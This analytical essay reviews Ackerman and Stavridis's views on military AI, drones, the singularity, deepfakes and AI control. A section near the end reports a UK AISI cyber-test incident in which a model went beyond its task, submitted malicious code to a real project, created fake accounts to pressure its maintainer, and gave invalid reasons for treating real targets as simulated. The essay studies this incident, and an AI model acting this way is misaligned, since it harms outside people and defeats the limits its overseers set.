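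Stavridis may be right in his Libya argument that AI could reduce civilian deaths, but he was too optimistic in saying it could do so "easily." In late February 2026, a missile hit a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children, in a war in which the US military reportedly used AI to select targets on a large scale for the first time. Investigators blamed a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that didn't share information, not the AI, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But an AI adviser can't warn a commander about a note it never receives, and choosing targets faster leaves people with more of them to check.

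### Low technology or matching technology

In 2021 Ackerman and Stavridis warned against relying too much on technology. NPR's Mary Louise Kelly asked them about a line spoken by an American admiral in their novel *2034*, that the way to defeat technology is with no technology. Stavridis made a narrower point in KALW's *Years Of Military Service Helped Inform '2034'*. An enemy can jam or destroy GPS, he said, so the Navy was going back to sextants and paper charts, and the armed forces needed "a Plan B". Ackerman added that a former jihadist had told him insurgents beat the Americans in Iraq "with sticks and stones". He said that too much reliance on technology can make people complacent about what war is.

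In a March 2024 interview on KALW, Kelly asked whether the lesson applied to AI. Ackerman thought it did, though he mostly meant that people can learn from how earlier generations adapted to new technology. Stavridis disagreed, telling her, "You have to match your opponent's technology." He said these technologies are too profound for a country to stay out of them and hope for the best.

This probably wasn't a change of mind, since he proposed the yearly exercise without GPS to Bergen only two months later. He wanted to call it "blinding the elephant", after the chapter in *2034*, and thought the services were spending too little time learning to fight without their networks. Plan B prepares a country for the failure of its own technology, but it still has to match the enemy's technology in case that works. For example, a destroyer's crew can navigate with a sextant, but they also need a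 way to stop a swarm. Ackerman told Bergen that forces will have to switch quickly back and forth between low and high technology, which is probably the best short statement of their joint view.

A country can sometimes match an opponent's technology with something much simpler, as has happened in the war in Ukraine. Jamming has been the most effective way to stop drones there, and soldiers have also hung up wire nets, according to CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024). To get round the jamming, Ukrainians have worked on AI that finishes the attack and on drones that trail a fibre-optic cable for kilometres.

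The CNAS study appeared a month before the drone-swarm essay and is a useful check on it. It found that drones had changed the battlefield without revolutionising war. People still piloted most of them, and both sides used them in "stacks rather than swarms", with several operators coordinating different kinds of drone. Small drones carried too little explosive to replace artillery. Neither side kept an advantage for long, because the other copied it. The study covers the war only up to August 2023, and it notes that more autonomous, better connected drones might bring a revolution later. Ackerman and Stavridis also said that moment had not yet arrived, so the two accounts differ less on the facts than their titles suggest.

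By September 2025, The Wall Street Journal (2025) was reporting that AI-powered drone swarms had entered the battlefield. The essay was right that swarms were coming, and they arrived within 18 months of its publication. Its bigger forecast was that hundreds of drones acting together would overwhelm advanced ships and aircraft, and that whoever won the AI arms race would have a "profound military advantage". The first use of swarms in Ukraine doesn't establish that. The copying that CNAS found is evidence against a lasting advantage, as is the copying of AI models in the wider race with China.

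The Pentagon is now organising around cheap drones. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth announced plans for the command in September 2026, and that it is to reach its first working stage by October 2027. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", the comparison between the cost of a drone and the cost of a missile, which the essay left out. Hegseth named the project after Agincourt, where English longbowmen defeated armoured French knights in 1415, though Vincent points out that France went on to win the war. Stavridis had used the same battle in his 2023 column to show how suddenly a new weapon can change war.

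## The singularity, control of AI, and what governments should do

In 2024 Ackerman and Stavridis worried mostly about what people would do with AI. They said little about people losing control of it, partly because they think of the singularity as a merger of humans and machines, which leaves no separate machine to lose control of. By 2026 Stavridis was saying that people must get control of AI agents quickly. But in their interviews, neither man has said what governments should require AI companies to do to keep AI under control.

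### What "singularity" means

The oldest version of the idea comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing. In 1965 he pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

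Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay. He stressed that people can't predict what will happen once minds greater than their own exist. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops being defined, often because it grows to infinity. If AI's abilities doubled in one year, and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on add up to 2. Real machines would run short of chips or electricity first. Such a feedback loop differs from ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time.

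Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* predicts the singularity for 2045 and describes it as the culmination of a merger between human biology and technology, which would let people keep up with machines.

Ackerman and Stavridis follow Kurzweil on the singularity. Stavridis told Intercontinental Exchange's podcast, *Inside the ICE House*, that he took the blame for bringing Kurzweil's ideas into *2054*, and described the singularity as biology, engineering and computing coming together into "a very new, distinctive force". He told Publishers Weekly that Kurzweil's book was "extremely prescient". Ackerman told the Carnegie Council that the singularity is the moment when "molecules and microchips become almost indistinguishable". On the podcast, he said this merger of biology and technology needn't look like cyborgs, and gave COVID vaccines as an example of technology people already inject. But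 if vaccines count, the merger began in the 1790s, and it is hard to see how countries could still race to reach it first.

One passage quoted by Fox News does sound like Good's description. It describes an "intelligence explosion" that compresses thousands of years of evolution into months or weeks. But the article attributes this definition to the novel, and even there, the explosion happens when human and machine learning join "into a single consciousness".

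Ackerman argues that the first country to reach the singularity will dominate the others. He describes the singularity as Kurzweil does, as a merger of humans and machines, but a merger alone wouldn't give a country a runaway lead. His argument depends on something like Good's intelligence explosion, and he leaves out Good's condition about keeping the machine under control.

Ackerman also said on the podcast that Kurzweil asks whether robots will inherit the earth and answers yes, "but they will be our children". The line comes from a 1994 *Scientific American* article by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and Ackerman probably came across it in Kurzweil's book. Ackerman takes it to describe a future in which people can't tell a robot from their own child. The image is less comforting given that parents don't control their grown children.

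### Fears and hopes in 2024

Stavridis was sure that people would eventually turn the merger into a weapon. He told the podcast that the body replaces many of its cells every few days, so an enemy who could interfere with the process could do great harm. The lining of the gut does renew itself that quickly, but heart muscle, the target in the novel, replaces only about 1 percent of its cells a year in a young adult, and fewer later in life. Gene editing doesn't have to wait for cells to divide, but doctors still have to get the editing molecules into the patient, often by infusion, so remote editing remains fiction. AI could also help someone make a dangerous pathogen, a nearer danger that neither man brought up in these interviews.

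Speaking to Bergen on Audible's podcast, Stavridis warned of deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI, including videos and robocalls that sound exactly like Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Thousands of New Hampshire voters had already received such a call in January 2024, in which a fake Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Within weeks, federal regulators ruled that existing limits on artificial voices in robocalls applied to AI.

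Ackerman raised a wider concern at the Carnegie Council, asking how a democracy can work without "a general consensus as to what is true and untrue". He said that Americans who follow different news already live in different realities. He thought that as the boundary between biology and technology blurs, so will the one between real and manufactured experience. That link is weak, because people can make fake videos with software alone, without any merging of biology and technology.

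AI may also be a smaller part of the problem than the novel suggests. Stavridis said that the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 strongly influenced the book's civil conflict. Many of the rioters falsely believed that the election had been stolen, a claim that spread without the help of deepfakes. Better fakes could still make the problem worse by persuading people of false things and giving them an excuse to dismiss true ones.

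Both men also have hopes for AI. Stavridis compared it to the printing press, which people could have called incredibly dangerous because it put learning in everybody's hands. He said the press led to bad things but also to many marvellous ones. The comparison fits deepfakes quite well, since readers gradually learned which printed matter to trust, though this took generations and they fought religious wars in the meantime. It fits AI agents poorly, because they can take actions nobody specified, while a press prints only what its printer has set.

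Ackerman cited the myth of Pandora's box and said people forget that hope remained at the bottom after all the evils had flown out. In Hesiod's version, however, hope stays shut inside, and scholars still disagree about whether that is good or bad for humanity.

Stavridis also had a more practical hope, that AI could become a fact checker and put a "stamp of approval" on things. There is some evidence that AI can do part of this. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, people talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But these people had agreed to talk to the chatbot, and Stavridis saw the difficulty himself when he asked who would write the algorithm and decide what counts as checked. He had just said that there are no trusted sources today, and people who trust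 no news source have little reason to trust an official AI fact checker.

### Getting control of AI agents

In all these examples, the danger comes from people who use AI badly. Even when Stavridis said in 2024 that people have to steer AI, he didn't suggest that it might resist.

He went further in 2026, when he said on the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's podcast that "we absolutely need to get control on these AI agents" because they are "getting really smart, really fast". The question, he said, was what role the US government should have in ensuring that these technologies "don't go crazy". This is the closest either man comes to warning that AI might act against its makers' wishes. But he called it a "long conversation" and moved on, so he may have meant agents that defy people, criminals who use them, or both. When NPR interviewed both men that May on *All Things Considered*,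 AI came up only as the subject of *2054*.

An incident in July 2026 gives the stronger reading some support. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said no real-world harm resulted.

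AISI deliberately made the test permissive. Its *Incident Report* explains that staff give models access to the open internet and disable some safety filters to see what the models can do. Nine in 43 is therefore a poor guide to how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. People also did not fully lose control, because AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and investigated. AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

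The follow-up is more worrying than the incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. That alone could be an honest mistake, but the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

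So Stavridis had reason to worry about agents that can do damage and don't reliably keep to their limits. The remedies available to AISI were less dramatic than his language. It could restrict internet access, monitor traffic, and refuse to take a model's stated reasons at face value. The incident happened inside a government laboratory, so giving the government a role doesn't guarantee control.

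### Software is moving faster than the merger

Neither the AISI incident nor most of AI's recent progress involved a merger with human biology. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete at least half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that on largely software tasks this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached 27 hours for the best public models.

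AI is also speeding up the research that produces better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the increase.

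This looks more like the start of Good's feedback loop than Kurzweil's merger, but a single doubling in the speed of progress isn't yet an explosion, in which each gain speeds up the next. Mowshowitz says METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

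The models are also weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is more like these tasks than like coding, because no program can check the choice right away. If AI stays weak at judgement, people will remain part of the loop and slow it down.

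None of this rules out a merger by 2054. Brain implants exist, although so far they mainly help people with paralysis control computers. But Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029, sixteen years before his singularity. Ackerman and Stavridis covered the end of his timetable and mostly skipped the years in between, when very capable machines exist but people haven't merged with them. People will most need to be able to control AI during that period, which may be close, according to METR's evidence.

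### What the two men ask of government

Stavridis told the Carnegie Council that America needs a long-range national strategy like China's, but he didn't say what should be in it. He was answering a question about the shift of power towards Asia and the global South, not about AI, though he wanted the strategy to cover "all the kinds of changes we are talking about", which included technology. He praised China's strategy for being "linear". That may be a poor quality in a plan for AI, because the length of the tasks AI can complete grows about tenfold in a year at the rate Kinniment and colleagues measured.

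On education, Ackerman said that countries would have to teach the young and perhaps retrain their workforces. Stavridis wanted schools to prepare children for AI, and he thought it dangerous that the average child gets a smartphone at a little over ten. He also speculated that an implanted chip might one day save people from learning Spanish. Neither named a programme, a budget or a minimum age for owning a phone.

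Stavridis said only that people would have to agree on how to do AI fact-checking. If the US government tried to certify what is true, it would soon face a First Amendment challenge. It might be easier to agree on a more modest rule based on the cryptographic records that cameras and editing software can attach to a picture. These records show where the picture came from and how someone changed it, and viewers can then decide what to believe.

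By 2026 both men were also worried about powerful companies. According to the show notes for The Chuck ToddCast, they argued that some corporations are beginning to rival states, and that governments will have to prevent companies from using violence on a large scale. The notes present this as a prediction about what states will do to protect their monopoly on force, and don't mention how they should do it.

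Stavridis was vaguest about the federal role in controlling AI, where details matter most. In the interviews, neither he nor Ackerman proposed requiring companies to get a licence before releasing their most capable models, making safety tests compulsory, or pausing development. A pause would be hard to reconcile with Stavridis's 2024 remark to KALW that in the competition between great powers "both sides know they have to have this technology".

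The domestic reform he proposes most often is a new centrist party, which he was still recommending in 2026. It might ease some of the divisions that make deepfakes effective, but it wouldn't restrain an AI agent. A new party also looks risky in the novel *2054*, where the president who founds one won't give up power.

This vagueness is more defensible in Ackerman than in Stavridis. Ackerman told Fox News that he likes books that leave him asking questions, and a novelist doesn't have to draft laws. Stavridis, however, advises the government and has been quite specific about backup cables and exercises without GPS.

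The Trump administration has been more specific than either man, though it has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed a set of them called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

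Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these deadlines, but the deadlines are only promises, so a company that misses one breaks no law. The companies must also hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so the auditors may have little to audit against at first. The companies also control how much the public learns from an audit. METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted its report, but still couldn't publish most of its best evidence.

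Stavridis wanted control of AI agents "pretty damn fast". The standards are due four months after the signing. If the trend Kinniment and colleagues measured continues, the length of the tasks AI can complete will roughly double in that time.
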